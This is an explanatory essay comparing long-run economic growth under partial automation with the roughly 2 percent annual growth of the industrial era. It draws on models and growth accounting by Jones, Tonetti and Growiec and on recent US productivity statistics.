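# Economic growth under partial automation compared with the industrial era

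## How fast the industrial era grew, and how growth models look ahead

For most of recorded history, output per person hardly changed. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has risen by about 2 percent a year in the leading economies, fast enough to double every 35 years. Machines contributed much to this growth, first by replacing muscle power and, since the digital computer, by also taking over a growing share of mental work.

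*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth theory literature, finds that if machines could replace people in all work, growth would speed up radically under nearly all the usual assumptions. The outcome is much less clear under partial automation, where production still needs people for some cognitive tasks. Long-run growth might then be faster than in the industrial era, or slower, or might stop. Much depends on whether existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier or harder, how far machines take part in research, whether automation keeps advancing, and how much the tasks left to people limit the rest of production.

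### Two percent a year

Economists usually use the United States as the benchmark because it has been at the technological frontier for about a century, meaning its firms already use the most productive methods known. Countries behind the frontier can grow by copying those methods, while growth at the frontier depends much more on new knowledge. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones puts growth in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) per person at roughly 2 percent a year, after inflation, for the past 150 years. Over that period, 2 percent annual growth multiplies income almost twentyfold, compared with between four and five times at 1 percent.

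A straight line fits the record well but not perfectly. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, calculate that growth averaged 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007, with 1.76 percent before 1929 and 2.23 percent after. It reached 2.50 percent between 1950 and 1973, then fell to 1.82 percent until 1995. Some of the increase after 1929 comes from changes in measurement, since the later figures use better price indexes and count some intellectual investment as output. In the 2010s, output per hour worked rose by about 1.5 percent a year, which Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts at roughly half the rate of the 1995 to 2004 boom. So "about 2 percent" covers a range of perhaps 1.75 to 2.5 percent, depending on the decades, and a model that yields 2.2 percent is consistent with industrial-era growth.

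The industrial era began with growth well below the 2 percent a year of the mature industrial economy. *The Maddison Project* (GGDC, 2024), a database of historical incomes at the University of Groningen, includes estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. They show pockets of growth before 1820, but according to the project, the world economy as a whole started to accelerate only after that year. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) find that productivity in England, where industrialisation began, did not grow before 1600 and then grew 2 percent *per decade* until 1800. Between 1810 and 1860 it grew 5 percent per decade, or about half a percent a year. Output grew faster, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of its acceleration to the falling importance of land in production.

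World income per person has grown more slowly than income at the frontier over the whole period. Globechart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita*, a summary page that draws on the Maddison series, gives a world average of $1,102 in 1820 and $15,200 in 2020, in 2011 dollars, or growth of 1.3 percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates growth of 2.07 percent a year for 1950 to 2024, which is much closer to the American rate. The two rates are similar partly by coincidence, because the world figure includes poorer countries catching up with methods that richer ones already had.

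### Total output and output per person

Many growth figures describe total output, which rises with population as well as with income per person. Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics whose model appears below, remarks that global GDP doubles every 20 to 30 years (Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*), which means growth of 2.3 to 3.5 percent a year. These rates aren't comparable with the 2 percent benchmark, because part of each comes from population growth.

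According to HumanProgress, a website on long-run living standards, world output rose from $1.2 trillion in 1820 to $121 trillion in 2018, a hundredfold increase, or 2.3 percent a year. Income per person grew by about 1.3 percent a year over nearly the same period, so population growth accounts for the remaining percentage point or so.

| What grows | Period | Percent a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
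| US output per person | 1870–2007 | 2.03 | Fernald and Jones |
| World output per person | 1820–2020 | 1.3 | Globechart |
| World output per person | 1950–2024 | 2.07 | *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* |
| Total world output | 1500–1820 | 0.3 | HumanProgress |
| Total world output | 1820–1900 | 1.3 | HumanProgress |
| Total world output | 1900–2018 | just over 3 | HumanProgress |

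Confusing growth in total output with growth in output per person can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model with a constant population predicts growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is slower than the 3 percent a year at which total world output has grown since 1900, but modestly faster than the growth of output per person, which is the right comparison when population is constant.

### Why 2 percent may not be a steady state

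Jones has argued for more than twenty years that the economy has not settled on its long-run path, although economists have conventionally read a century and a half of steady growth as a sign that it has. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) sets out the theory of growth behind his argument. Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and if people produce the ideas, the stock depends on how many people are looking for them. Income can then keep growing only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

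In semi-endogenous growth models, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a time, as a larger share of people goes into research, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. In the very long run, income per person therefore grows at a rate of γ × n, where n is the population growth rate and γ measures how strongly income responds to the number of researchers.

American history does not look like that long run. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, observed that fewer than 25 percent of American adults had finished high school in 1940, against more than 80 percent in 1993. In the five leading research economies (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom), the share of workers in research more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1993. A single such increase has a "level effect", meaning that growth is faster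 only until income reaches a higher path. A long series of increases can hold growth steady for decades above the rate the economy could sustain. Jones calls this a constant growth path, as distinct from a balanced growth path, which could go on forever.

Average schooling rose by 0.09 years each year, and studies of wages suggest that a year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7 percent, so education contributed 0.63 percentage points of annual growth. The research share grew by 3.6 percent a year and the labour force by 1.2 percent. Multiplying these rates by γ, set at 0.268 so that the parts add up to actual growth, gives contributions of 0.97 and 0.32 points. Of the three sources, only labour force growth could continue indefinitely. Fernald and Jones extended the exercise to 2007 with a different index of workers' skills, and Jones's 2021 paper added two more sources of growth.

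| Source of US growth (percentage points a year) | Jones 2002, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones 2021, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Better allocation of talent | not separated | not separated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | does not apply | does not apply | 0.2 |
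| Capital and other shifts | 0.08 | about 0 | 0 |
| Growth in the number of workers | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first two columns break down output per hour and the third breaks down output per person, so only the third has an entry for the share of people in work. "Better allocation of talent" refers mainly to the decline of discrimination. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. None of the columns has an entry for automation, although *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces most productivity growth to improving machines. That paper uses "automation" for physical as well as cognitive tasks.

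The education figure is firmer than the split between research share and population because it rests on a large body of wage data. For the split, Jones's 2021 paper simply sets γ at one third and employment growth at 1 percent, then attributes the rest of the contribution of ideas to a rising research share. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But the lasting component remains a small share of growth under a range of assumptions. In the 2002 paper, it accounts for between 3 and 20 percent of growth for values of γ from 0.05 to 0.33, and it would still be only 25 percent if the research share had grown half as fast as the statistics suggest.

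If the theory is right, the old sources of growth can sustain only about 0.3 percent a year, and less if population shrinks. It is very uncertain how soon growth would fall that far. For an economy whose stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year and whose long-run rate is 1 percent, Jones calculates that half of the slowdown could take 14 years or 203, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Some of the slowdown may already have happened. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of capital and labour combined, grew by 1.1 percent a year in American private business from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from then until 2022. Research employment in the United States, Europe and Japan also grew more slowly after 2002, as the theory would predict, though Jones offers this only as one possible explanation for the slower productivity growth.

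An economy that settles at 1 percent annual growth grows at half the industrial-era rate, but three times the rate Jones's accounting implies without new sources of growth. That lower rate also assumes that people do the research, an assumption Jones himself says artificial intelligence might overturn.

### Hardware and software

To study that possibility, a model has to let machines do research as well as factory work. In *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec (2023) does this by replacing the usual division of inputs into capital and labour with one into hardware and software. In his account, every act of production needs a physical action and instructions for it. Hardware is whatever performs the action, whether a human body or a machine, and software is whatever supplies the instructions, whether human thought or a computer program.

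Machines can replace people in both physical and cognitive work. An excavator replaces people digging with shovels, which is mechanisation. A spreadsheet replaces an office clerk doing arithmetic, which is automation in Growiec's narrower sense, the replacement of people in cognitive work. Both also make the remaining human work more productive. An excavator driver, for example, moves far more earth per hour of cognitive work than a foreman with a gang of diggers. However, hardware and software cannot replace each other, because production requires both instructions and something to carry them out.

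Three equations describe how this economy changes over time:

- New knowledge: dA/dt = Φ( G₁(ζN, K), G₂(Aᵠ·hN, Aᵠ·ψχK) ) − ωA
- Output: Y = F( G₁(ζN, K), G₂(A·hN, A·ψχK) )
- Capital: dK/dt = sY − δK

In the output equation, N is the number of people, K the stock of machines and A the stock of knowledge. The function G₁ combines people's physical labour, ζN, with machines to give hardware. G₂ combines human cognitive work with programs to give software. Human cognitive work is the number of people multiplied by their skill, h, and the knowledge they can draw on. Programs depend on the same knowledge, on the quality of the algorithms, ψ, and on the stock of programmable machines that can run them, χK. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the supply of working programs grows with the supply of computers. F then turns hardware and software into goods.

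The equation for new knowledge has the same form as the output equation, with Φ turning hardware and software into discoveries. Here K includes research capital (laboratory machines, instruments and computers). The knowledge equation also adds an exponent φ on knowledge and a loss term ωA. In the standard capital equation, people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share δ of existing machines wears out each year.

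The equations form a loop in which more output pays for more machines, more machines help produce both goods and discoveries, and discoveries raise output again. Growiec assumes that population, skills, algorithm quality and the saving rate eventually level off, so lasting growth has to come from machines and knowledge. In Jones's theory, the same assumption would end exponential growth. With a constant population, total output and output per person grow at the same rate, so the right industrial benchmark for the model's results is 2 percent rather than 3.

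Two of the model's assumptions are open to question. First, it fixes the fractions of people and machines that work in research, so it cannot show a society shifting its effort towards whatever has become scarce. Second, it assumes that knowledge improves only the software. Growiec assumes this because better designs can reduce the energy an action takes only up to a limit set by the laws of thermodynamics. Most earlier models let knowledge multiply the entire output of research, including the machines' contribution.

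Growiec then looks ahead by letting the number of machines per person rise without limit and asking which input is still scarce. That input determines the long-run growth rate, which the economy approaches as temporary effects fade. This rate is not a forecast for the next decade, or necessarily even for the next century, because temporary effects can last for decades, as Jones argues they have in the United States since 1950.

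### Why tasks that need people limit output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily programs can replace people in supplying instructions. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent and output stays the same. If σ is above one, the inputs replace each other easily, and output can grow without limit by increasing only one of them. If σ is below one, the scarcer input limits output, however abundant the other becomes.

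Growiec accepts that people and programs are good substitutes in any single step both can perform, because the same instruction has the same result whether it comes from a brain or a computer. His 2021 paper shows why they can still be poor substitutes in the work as a whole. A task may have two steps, neither of which can make up for a lack of the other, and machines may do only the first. In Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. At first, machines replace people, who move to the second step. Once everyone has moved, adding machines speeds up only the first step, which no longer limits how fast the job gets done. Jones calls the slow step a weak link.

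A calculation shows how severe the limit is. If M units of machine work and H units of human work have equal weight and σ is one half, the standard constant-elasticity formula gives an output of 2MH/(M + H). With one unit of each, output is 1. If human work stays at one unit, 10 units of machine work raise output to 1.82, 100 units to 1.98 and 1,000 units to 1.998, but no amount raises it to 2. With 1,000 units of machine work, doubling the human work almost doubles output. If σ were 2 instead, 1,000 units of machine work and one unit of human work would give an output of 266.

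In Growiec's model, the elasticity of substitution between people and programs (σ) is below one in the long run under partial automation, where at least one essential cognitive task needs a person, and above one under full automation, where machines can do every essential task. The size of the human part doesn't affect which case applies, but under partial automation it does affect how far output can rise. If human work has a weight of 1 percent in the same formula instead of 50, output can rise at most a hundredfold, which would take more than 230 years at 2 percent annual growth.

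The ceiling can also rise, because human cognitive work in the model is A × h × N, which grows with knowledge even when the number of people does not. When machines are abundant and automation is partial, the supply of software becomes proportional to A × h × N. Growth then depends on how fast knowledge can accumulate, which depends on the two remaining symbols, φ and ω.

### Spillovers and decay

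The spillover exponent φ states how strongly the existing stock of knowledge raises the output of new knowledge. Suppose that knowledge quadruples. In ordinary production this quadruples the effective software that a given number of people and computers can supply. In research the effect depends on φ:

| φ | Effective research software when knowledge quadruples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times as much |
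| 1 | 4 times as much, as in production |
| 0.5 | twice as much |
| 0 | no change |
| −1 | a quarter as much |

At a value of 1, knowledge helps research exactly as much as it helps production. At values below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder, just as a pond is harder to fish once the easy catch is gone.

Economists define "positive" and "negative" spillovers differently. Growiec calls spillovers positive when φ is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. In the tradition that Jones began in 1995, new ideas equal the number of researchers times Aᵠ (leaving aside duplicated effort), and spillovers are positive whenever φ is above 0, because past discoveries then raise each researcher's output. An exponent of 0.5 is thus positive for Jones and negative for Growiec, though both would agree that knowledge helps researchers. Growiec even uses "standing on shoulders" for every value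 above 0, including those he elsewhere labels negative. It is therefore safer to rely on the value of φ than on the label. Jones's rough estimate for the US economy, about −2, is negative under either definition.

A second difference is that Jones's exponent applies to the whole output of research, while Growiec's applies only to the software that goes into it, so an estimate from one model generally cannot be used in the other. The two exponents coincide when software is the bottleneck in research, because the number of discoveries is then proportional to Aᵠ × h × N, which is Jones's equation with skilled people as the researchers. Under partial automation, software is the bottleneck when φ is below 1.

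Knowledge decay, ω, is the share of useful knowledge that society loses each year. Most growth models leave it out and treat every discovery as permanent. Growiec gives three reasons for including it: scientific knowledge disappeared after the fall of Rome, new findings make old ones obsolete, and knowledge becomes harder for a human mind to reach as more of it accumulates. If ω were 1 percent, research would have to add 1 percent to the stock of knowledge each year to keep it from shrinking. Growiec thinks the true rate is very small, perhaps close to zero since printed books became common, and that digital storage should lower it further. However, in a model that runs to the infinite future, a very small rate of loss can produce different long-run results from a rate of exactly zero.

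## The United States since 1950: steady growth while automation advanced

Machines performed about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. Output per person grew by roughly 2 percent a year throughout. The industrial-era benchmark therefore partly reflects growth under partial automation, which makes the recent American past the natural first case to examine.

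The estimates of automated tasks come from Jones and Tonetti, who set out to measure how much of past growth came from automation. Their figures cover combine harvesters and welding robots as well as payroll software.

### Where the gains from automation come from

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on a fixed list of tasks. People and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, but the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is below one, so every task is a weak link. The list stays the same because each entry is something people have always had to do. Tilling the soil, for example, has remained the same task as farmers moved from working by hand to using an ox and plough, and now a satellite-guided tractor. New kinds of work, such as repairing computers, are not listed separately, and Jones and Tonetti leave a fuller treatment of them to future research.

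A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose a clerk processes a batch of invoices for $30, and a machine that could do the same job for $40 gets 5 percent cheaper every year. In the sixth year the machine's cost reaches $30 and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, because the batch costs $30 either way, but after another 14 years the machine processes the batch for less than $15, while a clerk would be hardly any faster than before.

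As long as technology improves gradually, switching tasks from workers to machines adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). One defensible answer to how much growth comes from automation is therefore "none". Jones and Tonetti compare this with the contribution of new firms, which depends on how long a firm counts as new. Companies such as Apple contribute very little to national output in their first year and a great deal afterwards.

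The later gains appear in the main equation of the accounting:

TFP growth = baseline progress + capital's share of income × machine advantage

Baseline progress combines the rate at which people get better at individual tasks with any improvement that helps all tasks equally. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Capital's share of income is the fraction of revenue that pays for machines and buildings rather than workers, and measures how much of production benefits from the machines' faster improvement.

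Capital's share falls when machines become cheap at a task and σ is below one, because firms then spend a smaller part of their money on that task. It rises when machines take over more tasks. The share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. From 1950 to 2000 the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the boost machines gave to growth stayed about the same size even as they did more of the work. Automation could therefore advance for decades without speeding up growth.

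### Freezing automation in 1950

To apply the equation, Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast machines took over tasks. By their count, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did, and this rate changed little between the periods.

Growth in labour productivity combines real human improvement with a side effect of automation. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, and the extra labour on each remaining weak link raises output per worker even if nobody has become better at anything. With σ at 0.3, this effect equals 1.7 divided by 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year. Subtracting the side effect leaves baseline progress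 of −0.1 percent a year.

Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, so the machines' contribution must account for all of that growth. Dividing that contribution by capital's average share of 35 percent gives a machine advantage of about 3.6 percentage points a year.

Official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education, so it is more plausible than it may seem that people did not otherwise improve at all in seven decades. Jones and Tonetti also guess that a graduate today would not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

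The figure of 3.6 points is a minimum, provided that firms on average automate tasks that use at least as much labour as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People spend many hours on the tasks they find hard, so automating those tasks offers the largest savings. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it against data on individual tasks.

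Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Machines keep improving at their actual rate, but only at the third of tasks they already performed. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, and further improvement in the machines then adds little to overall growth. TFP growth is 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of at least 87 percent of actual growth. Over the whole period, TFP rises by no more than about 12 percent, compared with an actual increase of about 140 percent.

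| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth (percent a year) | Machine advantage (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |

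The losses in most single industries are smaller partly because the freeze starts in 1987, which leaves less time for them to build up. In the computer industry, baseline progress of up to 9 percent a year explains most of TFP growth, so freezing automation there causes a relatively small loss.

The experiment divides up past growth and does not predict what a ban on further automation would have done. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that it keeps machines and people improving at their historical rates, although inventors who could not automate anything new would presumably have worked on something else.

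### How much depends on the measurement

The least certain input is the share of automated tasks. No statistical office records it, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines performed in different years, and Jones and Tonetti took the simple average. They call the measurement "heroic", and in an earlier draft of the paper, from January 2026, they warned that the use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results.

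They therefore repeated the calculation with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high as the one ChatGPT reported.

| Assumption (private business) | Baseline progress (percent a year, at most) | Machine advantage (points a year, at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
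| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not reported |

A lost share of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen after 1950. Machines improve faster than people under all three values of σ, and even at the lowest value automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth. Halving the automation rate weakens both results far more, since baseline progress then explains nearly all of TFP growth and machines improve hardly any faster than people.

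An error of that size could be hard to notice. If machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and took over the rest at half the measured rate, they would have reached about 64 percent by 2023 instead of 81 percent. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about how automated American business is today. The claim that most productivity growth came from automation is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on one language model's estimates. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal random errors but not a consistent bias.

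The results have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, the machine advantage was at least 5 points, and freezing automation eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarizes a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes "around half" of growth to automation. The figures of 3.6 points and 87 percent come from the March 2026 draft.

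In November, Jones and Tonetti (2026) released a new version of *Past Automation and Future AI* through the National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper's value of σ seems to have fallen during revision. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, reports that the paper used 0.2 by then. Neely's *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (2026) quotes a result that fits this value, in which output falls by 68 percent if tasks worth 1 percent of GDP suddenly become ten times less productive. The standard formula gives this loss when σ is 0.2, and a loss of about 39 percent when σ is 0.3. Making the same tasks ten times more productive raises output by less than 1 percent in either case. With σ at 0.2 and the other March figures unchanged, the machine advantage would be about 2.9 points.

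### Why computers did not speed up growth

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person working there is not 100 million times more productive. If any input could have raised growth through quantity alone, it should have been computing power.

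What firms pay to use computers helps explain why growth stayed steady. Jones and Tonetti find that payments for information technology were about 3.7 percent of the value produced by private business before the boom of the late 1990s and about 4.3 percent at its peak. The share has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers spread almost everywhere after 2000, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

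An input's share of income indicates how much output rises when a little more of that input is used. At a share of 3 percent, 10 percent more computing raises output by roughly 0.3 percent. With σ below one, computing's share falls as it becomes abundant, so further improvements add less to output. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to its falling price by using so much more of it that its share rose, and each further improvement would have added more to output.

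The computer share of income supports a low σ but cannot be used to measure it. If computers had always performed the same tasks and σ were 0.3, each doubling of computing relative to output would have cut the share by about 80 percent, leaving almost nothing after decades of doublings. The share is still 3 percent, which suggests that computers kept taking over new tasks and that this pushed the share back up, most visibly in the late 1990s. The figures therefore reflect both cheaper computing and wider use, and many combinations of the two could produce the same curve.

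Computers could also have contributed a lot to growth even though its rate stayed steady. In slides from May 2026, Jones suggests that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept American growth from slowing down. The freezing experiment points the same way, since growth stayed at 2 percent, whereas productivity would have almost stood still in the experiment's alternative. On this reading, continued automation was necessary to maintain the industrial-era growth rate but not enough to exceed it.

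### Hardware and software from 1968 to 2019

Jones and Tonetti's figures do not separate the automation of physical work from the automation of mental work. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) does so for the United States from 1968 to 2019, using Growiec's division of production into physical action and instructions.

Their data on people come from O*NET, an American database that describes almost 1,000 occupations. They scored each occupation for manual work, such as operating vehicles or controlling machines, treated the rest as cognitive, and weighted the occupations by hours worked. For capital, they counted buildings and other structures entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as software. They split 25 types of equipment according to the jobs that use them, assuming that manual workers use equipment with more hardware in it, which they describe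 as a tentative assumption. They also assumed that knowledge grew by 1.5 percent a year.

| Input | Growth (percent a year) | Contribution to GDP growth (points) | Contribution if job content changed over time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human physical labour | 0.8 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Physical capital | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human cognitive work | 2.8 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 4.8 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
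| Unexplained | | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total GDP growth | | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The total includes the effect of a larger workforce, so it is not comparable with the 2 percent benchmark.

Digital software grew fastest of the four inputs, and machines took on a larger share of both physical and cognitive work. Their share of hardware rose by about 60 percent over the period, and their share of software by about 88 percent. The two shares rose in parallel until the early 2000s, when automation of cognitive work began to advance faster. Digital software contributed most to growth in the 1970s and from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and less after that, even as automation sped up. Growiec and his co-authors speculate that this decline was a pause before a new wave of automation driven by artificial intelligence.

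Weak links are another possible explanation. Growiec and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.36 between human cognitive work and programs, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume across tasks. This similarity is only limited support, because Growiec and colleagues did not estimate their value separately. They chose it together with the other parameters so that the model would roughly match average GDP growth, labour's share of income and the wage gap between cognitive and manual work. They also treat people and machines as perfect substitutes in physical work, so only the cognitive side of their economy has the bottleneck that defines partial automation.

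Human cognitive work is the largest source of growth in this accounting, while machines explain nearly everything in Jones and Tonetti's. Much of the difference comes from accounting choices. More than half of the 2.8 percent growth in cognitive work is the assumed 1.5 percent growth in knowledge, which this calculation attributes to the people who use it. Jones and Tonetti explain only TFP growth, leaving out growth from having more workers and machines.

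The ranking also depends on how jobs changed. The main estimate assumes that each occupation's content stayed constant, so a secretary in 1968 did the same mix of tasks as one in 2019. As a check, Growiec and his co-authors added West German data on how work changed within occupations. The cognitive share of labour then rose by 29 percentage points instead of 6, and digital software overtook human thought as the largest source of growth. They regard this version as an upper limit because it extends the German trends in a straight line and applies them to American workers. The estimated elasticity barely changed, at 0.39.

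### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Both accountings end before language models were widely used. Bayesian Investor raises this objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector. Official statistics on output per hour worked run almost to the present, but they don't measure TFP or output per person.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) |
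|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| 2025, annual average | 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The figure for 2025 comes from Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reprints an official release, and the others from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figures cover American business outside farming. Productivity growth has clearly recovered from the weak years after the financial crisis, but only to about its average rate since 1947. In manufacturing, productivity has grown only 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019.

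Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 percent in the third, according to the first estimates listed by Newsroom America. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised the third-quarter figure to 4.9 percent, which lifted growth over the year to 2.4 percent from the 2.1 percent reported in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March 2026, the Bureau had already lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. Revisions of a few tenths of a point are as large as many of the effects economists are looking for.

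Some economists think artificial intelligence is already raising measured productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, as Fortune (2026) reported. He argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from that investment. His estimate is close to the official increase of 2.8 percent between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, but well above the annual average of 2.2 percent. Syverson points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, brought periods of faster productivity growth, but leaves open whether AI will do the same. The computer boom lasted only from 1995 to 2004, so even several strong years would not establish a new long-run rate.

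Workers' share of output has fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, this would happen if machines were taking over tasks faster than falling machine costs reduced spending on machines. Higher profits would also lower workers' share, and Growiec and colleagues list rising profits and mark-ups among the main economic trends since the 1980s. Because Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, their accounting would count such profits as income from machines.

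## When knowledge strongly aids research: constant growth, faster or slower than before

American growth stayed near 2 percent while machines took over more tasks. In Growiec's model, growth can continue at a constant rate even after automation stops advancing and the population stops growing, provided φ is at least 1, meaning that existing knowledge helps research at least as much as it helps ordinary production. *Industry 4.0?* has one scenario for φ above 1 and another for φ equal to 1. In both, people keep some essential cognitive tasks forever.

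An exponent φ above 1 would normally make growth explosive. If discoveries depended only on researchers and the knowledge they use, new knowledge would equal a constant times Aᵠ. The growth rate of knowledge would then be that constant times Aᵠ⁻¹, which rises without limit as A grows. But research in Growiec's model also needs hardware, and knowledge improves only the software (growth is faster if it also improves research machines). When φ is above 1, research software eventually outgrows research hardware, and the number of telescopes, sequencers and computers limits discovery.

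### The double engine

Once machines are the only bottleneck in research, the equation for new knowledge becomes much simpler. Each machine supplies α units of hardware, and each unit of hardware yields b_K discoveries when software is more than sufficient. Dividing by the stock of knowledge gives its growth rate. The growth rate of machines comes from the ordinary capital equation, divided by the stock of machines. In the long run both rates equal g, the growth rate of output:

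- Knowledge: g = α × b_K × (K/A) − ω
- Machines: g = s × F(α, γhN × A/K) − δ

The published paper has b_N in the first equation, but its definitions imply b_K. The symbol γ is the amount of effective software that one unit of human cognitive work supplies when programs are abundant. The term F(α, γhN × A/K) is output per machine.

The two equations have two unknowns, the growth rate and the amount of knowledge per machine, A/K. More knowledge per machine slows the growth of knowledge, because there are fewer machines relative to the stock they extend. It also speeds up the growth of machines, because each machine produces more output and part of that output becomes new machines. The two rates are therefore equal at only one value of A/K, and that value determines the growth rate.

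The economy also moves towards that crossing by itself. If machines grow faster than knowledge for a while, laboratories become better equipped and discovery speeds up, while output per machine falls and investment slows. Both changes bring the two growth rates back together.

Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, describes a dual growth engine. Research makes human cognitive work more productive, which raises output, and the extra output buys more research capital, which produces more discoveries. In Growiec's account, the key source of growth in the mature industrial economy was research that made human work more productive. The accumulation of machines now contributes to discovery as well as to production.

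Constant growth requires both new knowledge and machines in research. Without new knowledge, extra machines would soon lack instructions to carry out, and the output they added would no longer cover their replacement. If machines played no part in research, the only hardware in the laboratory would be human hands, whose number is constant. Society would then make at most a fixed number of discoveries each year, and the growth rate would fall towards zero even with φ above 1.

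Some evidence suggests that research capital matters this much. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) measures American research capital from 1968 to 2019 and uses patent applications to measure discoveries. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers is 0.7 to 0.8, so neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. Research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers by 2.1 percent, but after adjusting both for changes in productivity, the paper finds that capital was the scarcer input.

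Patents are an imperfect measure of discovery, because firms may have become more willing to patent what they find. The results largely hold when discovery is measured by productivity growth or a count of breakthrough patents instead of the number of applications. They support treating machines as an essential input to research, but do not establish that φ is above 1.

### Wages and the labour share

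When two inputs are poor substitutes, the one that becomes scarcer earns a larger share of income. On the constant growth path, hardware and software grow at the same rate, so neither becomes scarcer and their shares of income stay constant. Programs are abundant by then, so nearly all the income from software goes to the people who do the remaining cognitive tasks. The labour share therefore settles between zero and one. With the labour share and the number of workers both constant, wages rise at the same rate as output.

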